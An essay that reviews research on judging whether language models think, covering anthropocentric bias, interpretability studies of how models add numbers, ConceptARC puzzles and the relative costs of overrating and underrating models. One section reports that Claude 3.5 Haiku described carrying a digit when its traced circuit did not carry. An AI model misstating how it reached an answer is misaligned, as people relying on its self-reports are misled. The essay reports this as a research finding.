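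By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the models' reliance on word associations does not settle whether their strategy was real cognition. The models may have been repeating outlets' reputations from their training data, which would be useless for a new outlet, or they may have learned which features of an article go with careless reporting. Testing them on outlets too new to have a reputation would help distinguish these two possibilities.

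Mechanistic chauvinism is easy to confuse with anthropofabulation, since both can set a standard that no machine could meet. Suppose a model gets 98 sums out of 100 right. An evaluator who fails it, believing that people never make mistakes, is wrong about human performance and could be corrected with evidence of human errors. Another evaluator may know exactly how often people make mistakes, accept that the model does better, and still deny that it can add because it doesn't carry digits. The same evidence would not change this evaluator's mind, because the mistake is about process, not definitions or levels of performance.

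An unfamiliar method is still a reason for caution. We know from long experience where the method taught in school works and where it goes wrong, but we have no such experience with a method researchers have just found in a network. That justifies more tests, but a chauvinist rejects the method for being different, without waiting for the results.

### Humans as the only sure example

One objection is that it seems natural to measure language models against people, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking that uses language and the models learned from human writing.

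Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but not that it has to end there. They borrow the term "investigative kinds" from the philosopher Ali Boyle, whose *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2024) asks whether the capacities of other creatures belong to the same natural kinds as ours. A natural kind is a grouping found in nature, such as gold, rather than one people set up for convenience. As Millière and Rathkopf use the term, a human ability is an investigative kind when researchers use it as a guide to what to look for, but not as a set of conditions that every case must meet. For example, a zoologist who had seen only birds fly might begin by looking for wings and feathers. After seeing a bat, the zoologist would drop feathers from the list and still be studying flight.

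They add that whether a language model has some ability should be an empirical question. If the definition of the ability requires a particular material, such as neurons, no computer can have it, whatever experiments show. They therefore want to define abilities at the algorithmic level, by the steps a system carries out rather than the material it is made of. They expect researchers to revise these definitions as they learn more about how models work, and perhaps to end up with categories that do not match any human ability.

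Moving to the algorithmic level does not by itself prevent chauvinism. A definition of addition as working from right to left and carrying mentions no neurons, yet it excludes the rotating networks. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with beliefs, which it calls the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs. But if belief requires only making simple assertions or choosing between actions according to circumstances, a chess computer may have beliefs.

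Researchers have to decide how much detail to include when they define a capacity. Boyle (2020), in *Don't Ask*, argued that their theoretical interests help settle where one capacity ends and another begins. A teacher who wants to know why children forget to carry needs a detailed definition of addition, while an accountant who only wants correct totals does not. Neither definition is biased in itself, but it is biased to use the teacher's definition to tell the accountant that a machine cannot really add.

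### Whether the algorithmic level assumes functionalism

Ignoring what a system is made of sounds like functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Block gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In its first state, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel buys nothing but moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel buys a Coke, a dime buys a Coke and returns a nickel, and either coin puts the machine back in the first state. This describes both states completely without mentioning gears or chips. Functionalists think a far more complicated description of the same sort could define pain or belief.

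Block doubts that a non-human strategy can be real cognition. He imagines a body like yours with a crowd of little men inside its head, each following one rule. For example, when the card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, one of them presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out the program that describes you. If only the program matters, this head feels whatever you feel, and Block thinks a theory with that consequence is probably too liberal. He also argues that any version of functionalism that avoids such cases will be chauvinist, because it will deny minds to other systems that have them.

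How much this matters to Millière and Rathkopf depends on the ability in question. A room full of clerks who each follow one rule can obviously add, but it is much less obvious that the room can be in pain. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues are willing to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models on the ordinary evidence of behaviour, because people can understand these states without assuming much about their ultimate nature. They ask for greater caution about conscious experience.

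The hard cases, such as understanding, lie between adding and pain. Several theories give reasons why a body might matter to them, and Gilestro summarizes two. On causal theories of reference, a word or an internal state is about cups only if perception and action connect it to cups in the right way, and a model that has only read about cups lacks this connection. On embodied accounts, what people mean by words such as "heavy" depends on having lifted things. Some biological accounts go further and tie cognition to life, on the grounds that food and danger matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, while nothing is at stake for a program.

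Millière and Rathkopf's complaint about definitions works against someone who writes "neurons" into the definition of understanding, but it does not answer these theories. Someone can argue that understanding requires contact with the things one talks about without mentioning neurons, and a robot with cameras and hands might meet that requirement. A biological theorist can also propose, as an empirical hypothesis, that only living things have a certain ability, and then look for evidence.

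Their approach is therefore safest when the only question is whether a system can succeed at a task. In disputes about understanding or meaning, leaving out the body assumes part of what functionalists still have to prove.

### "It's just a next-token predictor"

Many dismissals of language models lack such a theory. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) examine arguments that a model cannot think because it is "just" something simple. They call this habit "Justaism", a mocking name from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

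The most common version of this objection is that a language model is just a next-token predictor. Hussain and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes. Selection for a simple goal can still produce a complicated system. They accept that the analogy is imperfect, since our ancestors lived in a richer environment than a collection of text. They add that developers now train most models further, using people's ratings of their answers and automatic checks for correctness, so models have often learned to do more than predict the next token.

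Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts tokens" can replace "it reasons" only if the two explanations compete and the first is better. Often they do not compete. Neurons firing and a wish for coffee can both explain why someone walks to the kitchen. Similarly, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may be both a prediction task and a reasoning task. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that the explanations sometimes do compete. If a model describes a feeling, the many descriptions of feelings in its training text plausibly explain its words without the model having any feeling.

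They also consider "it predicts tokens" a poor explanation because it fits any output and so can't be used to predict a particular one, but this is too sweeping. In 2024 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models trained on next-token prediction should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. How a model was trained can thus be good evidence about its weaknesses, provided that someone derives a specific prediction from it rather than merely saying that the model "just" predicts tokens.

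In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also reject this style of argument, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. They go further and claim that models such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. Hussain and colleagues do not make that claim. Refuting an argument against machine cognition does not show that machines have cognition.

The second kind of "just" argument is that a model is just a machine. If cognition is human by definition, the argument is valid, but Hussain and colleagues find that definition unhelpfully narrow. Biologists have learned a good deal by applying words like "emotion" and "self-awareness" to animals. A more moderate critic would only demand strong evidence, because people are easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and Block recalls that Weizenbaum's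 secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. That is a sensible reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to distrust a controlled experiment.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro generalizes the complaint about "just" arguments into what he calls the mimicry trap. In this trap, people are already convinced that some being cannot be intelligent. When it does something they would accept as intelligent in anyone else, they reclassify it as imitation to preserve that belief.

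Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose accomplished poems embarrassed those who defended slavery by claiming that Africans were intellectually inferior. In 1772, eighteen prominent citizens examined her to decide whether she had written the poems, and concluded that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything that happens to software.

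He offers seven questions for detecting the trap. Failing any one of the first three is enough:

- Would any evidence change the sceptic's mind?
- Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe?
- Does the conclusion follow from what the being is, whatever it does?

The other four concern whether the sceptic would apply the same standard to people, has changed the criteria after a machine met them, objects to how the machine succeeded, or counts the machine's learning against it. These are warning signs only if the sceptic makes such objections indiscriminately, because each can be reasonable. Block's objection to his machine, for instance, is entirely about how it succeeds.

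Gilestro then asks sceptics what result would persuade them, if models keep improving, that this is no longer mimicry. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and that the sceptic commits to in advance.

Gilestro applies this to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi holds that intelligence requires working with meanings, that language models work only with the form of text, and that they therefore lack intelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gilestro objects that Floridi names no observation that would count against the second premise, so nothing a model does could change the conclusion. He would withdraw the objection if Floridi or a supporter supplied such a criterion.

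The diagnosis is useful, but the third question is too blunt. A theory on which understanding requires a body rules out a bodiless program because of what the program is. That doesn't make the theory biased or false if there are independent reasons for the requirement. Gilestro seems to accept this elsewhere, since he treats theories of embodiment and grounding as legitimate. A version of the complaint also applies to his own definition of intelligence as achieving goals flexibly in many environments, since any system that does so counts as intelligent whatever goes on inside it. He says that he is asking rivals to state their definition precisely, not ruling them out.

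Hussain and colleagues make a similar distinction. They exempt from the charge of bias John Searle, who argued that a computer can follow rules for symbols without understanding them, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of text alone. All three may be wrong, but they say what is missing and why it matters, so others can argue with them. A dismissal looks like bias when the critic doesn't say what is missing, or would excuse the same lack in a person.

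### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

Likeness to humans is a fair requirement for anything claimed to be a model of the human mind. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and Binz and colleagues proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

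Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this commits the "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that a machine that produces the same output as people does so by the same mechanism, and then to explain its behaviour with a theory about people. Centaur was trained to predict human choices, so its good predictions are unsurprising, and many different mechanisms could produce them.

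They concentrate on one game, in which the player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first rocket flies to the red planet, which is not its usual one, and the player gets treasure. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who plans will switch to the other, because it usually goes to the red planet. Most people mix the two strategies.

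Da Pelo and colleagues use theories of how people play to derive four requirements for a human-like mechanism. It should make a small adjustment to its estimates after every reward, work out the value of each rocket from where it usually flies, remember the first choice until the reward arrives, and hold only three or four items in memory. They judge that Centaur meets only the third, so they give it 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It gets 0.96 for matching human behaviour and 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers. Structure counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, so Centaur's overall score is 0.42.

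Much of this scoring is reasonable as a measure of how well Centaur explains human play. People plan less when their memory is overloaded, and a model with practically unlimited memory cannot explain why. But using the same scoring to judge whether a system can reason would be mechanistic chauvinism, because it takes off marks for not forgetting. Half of the score for range also depends on sensing and moving, so a text-only program can never get more than 0.5 for it.

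Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that systems without human-like mechanisms can predict people as well as Centaur does. They gave five ordinary language models a file about the game and compared the models' choices with people's. When the researchers' results are converted to probabilities, Centaur gave a person's actual choice a typical probability of about 60%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the five, gave it about 58%. Guessing would give 50%.

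But the file told the models which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, information the human players could not have. When the researchers removed it, Llama 4 Maverick fell to about 51% and GPT-5.1 to about 50%, so the near-tie with Centaur came largely from the extra information. The researchers also warn that the figures are not strictly comparable, because they estimated the five models' probabilities by asking the same question 150 times but took Centaur's directly from the model.

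The experiment also has a problem as an argument about cognition in general. Da Pelo and colleagues say it shows that "non-cognitive systems" can produce the same outputs, but those systems are language models, and whether language models have cognition is the question in dispute.

Da Pelo and colleagues' main logical point, that matching human answers does not prove a human mechanism, doesn't depend on the experiment, and Millière and Rathkopf would agree with it. The disagreement is over Da Pelo and colleagues' further claim that today's AI systems cannot count as "cognitive" because they do not explain how people remember, reason or plan. Da Pelo and colleagues compare such systems to an aeroplane, which does not fly the way a bird does. The comparison supports their claim that Centaur is a poor explanation of human thought. But an aeroplane does fly, so the comparison does not support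 the claim that a machine with a different mechanism has no cognition.

A better basis for that second claim is the "minimal cognitive core" that they plan to develop. To have this core, a system would need to combine information from its senses, draw inferences that respond to feedback, and choose actions that affect what it perceives next. They think apes meet these conditions, so a system would not have to be human to qualify. A model that only reads and writes text would still not meet them, but its unlimited memory would no longer count against it.

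## How language models add numbers and solve abstraction puzzles

Millière and Rathkopf would accept a non-human method as a real competence if it is general and flexible. Applying that standard requires knowing what the method is. Researchers have traced how several language models add small numbers, and have asked other models to state the rules they use to solve puzzles made of coloured grids.

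### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model with 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features influenced which.

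When the model completes "36+59=" in a single pass, it follows two paths at once:

1. On the first path, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the second path, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
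3. The two results combine, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The model gets the sum without ever carrying a 1. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit identifies the right one as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 leads to 95 because 95 is closer than 85. If the estimate were 89, 85 would be closer, and the same method would give an answer that is ten too low.

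Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced how it produced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately. The model gave a plausible reason that was not the cause, as people do in choice blindness experiments.

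The model uses the last-digit path even in text that doesn't mention addition. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active when the model has to supply the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. The 6-and-9 feature is also active when the model reads a table of astronomical measurements and predicts the minute at which an observation ends. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as it does with the 9 when it works out (4 + 5) × 3.

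Lindsey and colleagues did not test how people add 36 and 59 in their heads. They say only that many people, like the model, have memorized the sums of one-digit numbers. The school method was designed for paper, and someone working mentally might instead add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or estimate the sum and then correct the last digit. A critic who says that the model does not add "as humans do" may therefore be comparing it with a written procedure that many people don't follow in their heads either.

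### Rotation around a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. They gave these models, which have between six and eight billion parameters, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside each model, the numbers lie roughly on a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase increases with its size, while its angle repeats at regular intervals. The models use intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 100 at once.

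On this account, a model adds two numbers by combining their angles, much as small networks do when they learn modular addition. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

| Numbers per full turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
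| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last row would be enough if the model could read angles perfectly, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95 on that circle. The other circles separate these numbers more widely, and the height on the staircase can distinguish 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix position of a different number. This pushed the model towards the answer for the substituted number. At its strongest, the effect was about 86% as large as when they inserted the model's real internal state for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

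Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the angles. The combined helix also explained Llama's answers less well, and they suspect that Llama uses other methods too. Llama was still the most accurate of the three models, getting 98.0% of the sums right compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

### A bag of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each help a little, rather than with a robust algorithm or a memorized table of answers.

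The main example is 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. The combined effects of these neurons make 158 the most likely answer, although no single neuron computes it.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule that a person would recognize. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

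They also asked why the method sometimes fails. On problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer a little less total support than on problems it got right. A lack of applicable rules doesn't explain this, because the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described either as following a narrow rule or as detecting an angle on the circle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons mainly as waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. When they replaced the real activity with this modelled activity, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance. But the activity of a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 doesn't repeat in this way, so rotation can't be the full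 explanation. Lindsey and colleagues' two paths involve both a last digit, which repeats every ten numbers, and a rough size, which doesn't repeat.

### What happens with larger numbers

The accounts make different predictions about sums outside the range that the researchers tested.

If a model adds by rotation, it should handle any pair of numbers on the helix, including pairs that were not in its training text. But GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so the model would need something new for three-digit numbers. Above 361, it receives a number in more than one piece, and rotation alone does not explain how it would join them.

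If a model relies on narrow rules, its accuracy should depend on which ranges and patterns its neurons cover. The rules may not work for numbers much larger than those the model often saw in training.

A model that adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit needs an estimate within 5 of the true sum, however large the sum is. For a sum of 95, that allows an error of about 5%, but for a sum of 95,000 it allows only about 0.005%. Unless the model has further features for the digits in between, it should get the last digit of a long sum right and make mistakes in the middle digits.

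None of the three studies tested these predictions on long numbers. Lindsey and colleagues analysed sums of numbers up to 99, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues went up to 1,000 with Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to 80% of the numbers and found that it also worked for the other 20%, which shows that the helix is a real pattern, but not that a model can add numbers that weren't in its training data. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and models are trained on a large part of the internet, which may include most of them, so a high score on these sums can't rule out a memorized table of answers.

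GPT-J's mistakes show how behaviour alone can mislead. When its answer was wrong, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28%. A teacher who saw a child's answers come out ten too low would suspect that the child had forgotten to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation for GPT-J. If it were right, answers ten too low would be especially common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they weren't. A more likely cause is that the circle of ten also promotes the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer.

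By the standard of generality, these models can add two-digit numbers, though some do it unreliably. Denying that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 just because it does not carry would be mechanistic chauvinism. But it is reasonable to doubt that the same circuit could add two ten-digit numbers in one pass, since nobody has found anything in these circuits like the column-by-column repetition of the school method. A model that writes out its working can carry digits as a child does, but these studies traced different methods.

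### The ConceptARC puzzles

Every sum has one right answer, whatever method produces it, but in an abstraction puzzle several rules can fit the same examples and give different answers on a new grid.

ConceptARC is a set of 480 such puzzles, designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below, with 30 puzzles for each. As in ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids and a new grid to transform. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the first results, in which people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 25%.

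In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received each grid either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as an image. The researchers also varied whether the models could write and run Python code. The table shows the share of grids the models got right with a medium amount of reasoning.

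| | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

People, who saw only pictures, got 73% right. This is lower than the 91% from 2023, probably because Beger and colleagues count only first attempts. Some of the models' failures were also due to formatting. Accepting correct grids with the wrong punctuation raises Claude Sonnet 4's score in the first column from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost equal to people's 73%.

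The study's main purpose was to find out how the models reached their answers. Each model had to state its rule in words along with the grid, and the researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. The next table covers only correct grids. For the models, it includes only the text condition with Python.

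| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, summarizes this as about 70% intended rules for the models and about 90% for people. The figure for people leaves out answers the researchers could not classify because the person gave no rule or an unclear one. With those answers included, the human share could be anywhere from 74%, about the same as o3's, to 93%. The lower end is unlikely, since it would require that none of the missing or unclear rules was the intended one. The researchers' word counts also suggest a real difference, as people's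 rules mention objects and shapes far more often, while the models' rules more often mention cells, rows and numbers.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the people saw colours and the models saw digits. A person who saw only digits might also notice that the larger number always wins. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that others have used high scores on the digit version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their data contain a hint that the digits matter. Without Python, o3 got only 59 correct grids from pictures across two levels of reasoning effort, and it gave an unintended rule for four of them (about 7%), compared with about 21% at the same settings with text. These correct grids probably came from the easiest puzzles, though, and o3 gave an incorrect rule for 14 of them.

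### When the rule is better than the answer

In the image condition, the models often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and a correct grid for 29.2%. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, so judging Gemini by its grids alone would underrate its grasp of the concepts by a factor of four. Many of the mistakes were visual, such as miscounting the rows of a grid or placing an object one cell off. Reading a picture accurately is not part of grasping a concept like "inside", so poor vision is a good candidate for an auxiliary factor.

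With text, by contrast, accuracy on the grids overstates how often the model finds the intended rule. When o3 could use Python, it got 75.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only about 57% of all the puzzles.

Both conclusions assume that the stated rules accurately describe how the models solved the puzzles, and the addition study shows why that is risky. Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid the model produced and found that they matched in more than 90% of cases. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried would pass the same test, because carrying also gives 95. This comparison is more informative when the answer is wrong. If an odd rule leads to a particular wrong grid and the model produces exactly that grid, the rule probably played a part in producing it. The models also had to write the rule first, so it could influence the grid. Mitchell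 calls stated rules only a first approximation to the mechanism.

A single stated rule is also weak evidence of what a model can do. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, and the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Across all its text conditions, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, so it seems to find the intended concept much more often than it settles on it.

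### Shortcuts and sound rules

Beger and colleagues say only that unintended rules differ from the ones people would use, not that they are wrong. Whether a rule would work on new grids of the same kind matters for deciding whether a model has a general ability. The table gives six of the rules they report, each with a case where it would fail.

| Puzzle | Model's rule | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
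| Remove the top and bottom objects | Gemini: remove the first two shapes, ordered by size and then by colour number | The test grid itself, which Gemini got wrong |
| Give the colour in the middle | Claude: list the rarest numbers and give the second smallest | Giving the colours different numbers |
| Find the shape at the bottom of a pile | Claude: choose the colour that fills the least of the box around it | A shape with many gaps at the top of the pile |
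| Remove stray cells | o3: give each cell the commonest colour among its four neighbours | A line one cell wide, which would lose its tip |
| Remove the magenta outside a shape | Gemini: remove magenta cells that touch black connected to the grid's edge | A solid magenta block, whose middle touches no black |
| Extract one copy of a repeated object | o3: delete the background, then find the shortest repeating pattern | An object with gaps in it |

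The first three are shortcuts that rely on the numbering of the colours or on a coincidence in the examples, and have nothing to do with position. A shortcut can be hard to catch. Claude's rule for the pile of shapes, for example, would also have given the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids.

The other three do each use something closely related to the concept. Being connected to the edge of the grid is a sensible definition of being outside. Gemini applied it cell by cell, so it fails on thick shapes, but replacing "cells" with "shapes" would fix it. o3's rule for repeated objects works for any colour, any number of copies and any solid object. Beger and colleagues say it "bears no relation to the intended concept". That is fair if the question is whether o3 thinks about objects as people do, but finding the smallest repeating unit is a reasonable way to extract one copy. Counting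 the rule as evidence against the model's general ability, alongside a rule about colour numbers, would be a mild case of mechanistic chauvinism.

We therefore can't tell from the shares in the study how often the models lacked a general rule, because one category contains both kinds of rule. Testing each rule on new grids would separate them. Beger and colleagues ran one such experiment on the older ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". This change would break a rule about larger and smaller numbers but not a rule about shapes. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15% on average.

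The researchers conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. That is plausible, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to the rules it uses. Even if shortcuts caused the whole drop, GPT-5.2 solved more than four-fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the digits as with them.

### How a circuit can mislead

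Evidence from inside a model also has pitfalls, though it seems more secure than a stated rule. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activity of one part of the network. The researcher then inserts that activity while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part seems to carry information about the city.

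In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe how this inference can fail when researchers replace only one direction in the activity, meaning one combination of its numbers.

For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for every normal prompt, but changing it would change the answer. A researcher takes the Colosseum prompt and patches in the Eiffel Tower's value along the direction in which both numbers rise together, which amounts to patching their sum. The patch has to raise the sum from −1 to 1, so it adds 1 to each number, changing the activity from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second number has changed, the model answers "Paris". The researcher appears to have found where the model stores the city, although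 neither number affects the answer in normal use.

This illusion is less of a threat to two of the addition studies, because Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's whole internal state with its fitted version, and Nikankin and colleagues switched off whole neurons. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which the model might never reach on its own. Their strongest evidence is that the answers changed in specific, predictable ways, such as from 1995 to 1998.

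Even a genuine circuit may be only part of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even their published examples, which are successes, capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Such examples can prove that a model has a method, but not how often the model uses it. When researchers find no circuit, they may have missed one that exists.

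Researchers can also find only what they are able to recognize. Nikankin and colleagues note that they sorted neurons into types that make sense to people, and that the model may divide the work differently. This is a form of anthropocentric bias in the search itself. A general method unlike any procedure people know could look like a collection of unrelated rules.

Researchers can't trace a person's addition in this way, so claims that a model adds differently from people compare the model's circuit with the procedure taught in school or with people's accounts of how they add. Lindsey and colleagues' model also described the school procedure when asked how it added, although its circuit worked differently.

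## Correcting one bias without falling into the other

Evaluators who learn to look for hidden hindrances and unfamiliar methods may start to excuse every failure. They may also start to dismiss every success if they learn to distrust fluent answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn against correcting one bias in a way that strengthens the other. When both errors are possible, how an evaluator should act depends partly on how serious the consequences of each would be.

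### What each error costs

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, sort 21 concerns about overrating language models into five groups: epistemic, affective, human agency, normative, and societal and institutional. They worry especially that people act on a system's suggestions as they would on a friend's or a trusted expert's, while it is still an open question whether the system has the abilities people credit it with.

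In research, overrating machines usually leads to hype. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, says that hype encourages people to deploy systems recklessly where mistakes do serious harm. But he writes mainly about the opposite error, "underclaiming", which means implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are.

In 2017, for example, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers that analysed language models, all from one 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer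 DeBERTa scored 96%.

Some test sets exaggerate failure by design, because their makers keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model then scores zero no matter how capable it is. Bowman points out that a careful person could also score zero on a test made up only of questions on which they disagreed with the majority.

Bowman thinks underclaiming damages researchers' credibility. A company that sees its hiring software work well has little reason to believe researchers who say the software understands nothing, and it may then also ignore their accurate warning that the software is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for harm. Bowman expected better language technology to make mass surveillance and misinformation campaigns far more effective, and argued that society cannot prepare for this without a clear picture of what systems can already do. The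 same reasoning applies when a test misses a dangerous ability. If evaluators test a model's hacking skills without giving it tools or time to reason, its developer could take a low score as grounds to release it without safeguards.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose wrongly crediting a model with an ability does harm *A*, wrongly denying it does harm *B*, and the model has the ability with probability *p*. Acting as if the model has the ability does (1 − *p*)*A* harm on average, and acting as if it lacks the ability does *pB*. The first does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*).

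Caution should affect how sure people need to be before acting on a model's ability, but not their estimate of how likely it is to have that ability. For a hospital that wants a model to read scans unsupervised, misplaced trust might do 100 units of harm and needless distrust 5. The hospital should then wait until it is 100/105, or about 95%, sure that the model can do the job. For a developer deciding whether to guard against a model's hacking, a missed danger might do 100 units of harm and needless safeguards 5, so the developer should act once the probability that the model can hack passes 5/105, or about 5%. If each puts the probability at 50%, the hospital should act as if the ability is absent and the developer as if it is present.

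### Scepticism by default

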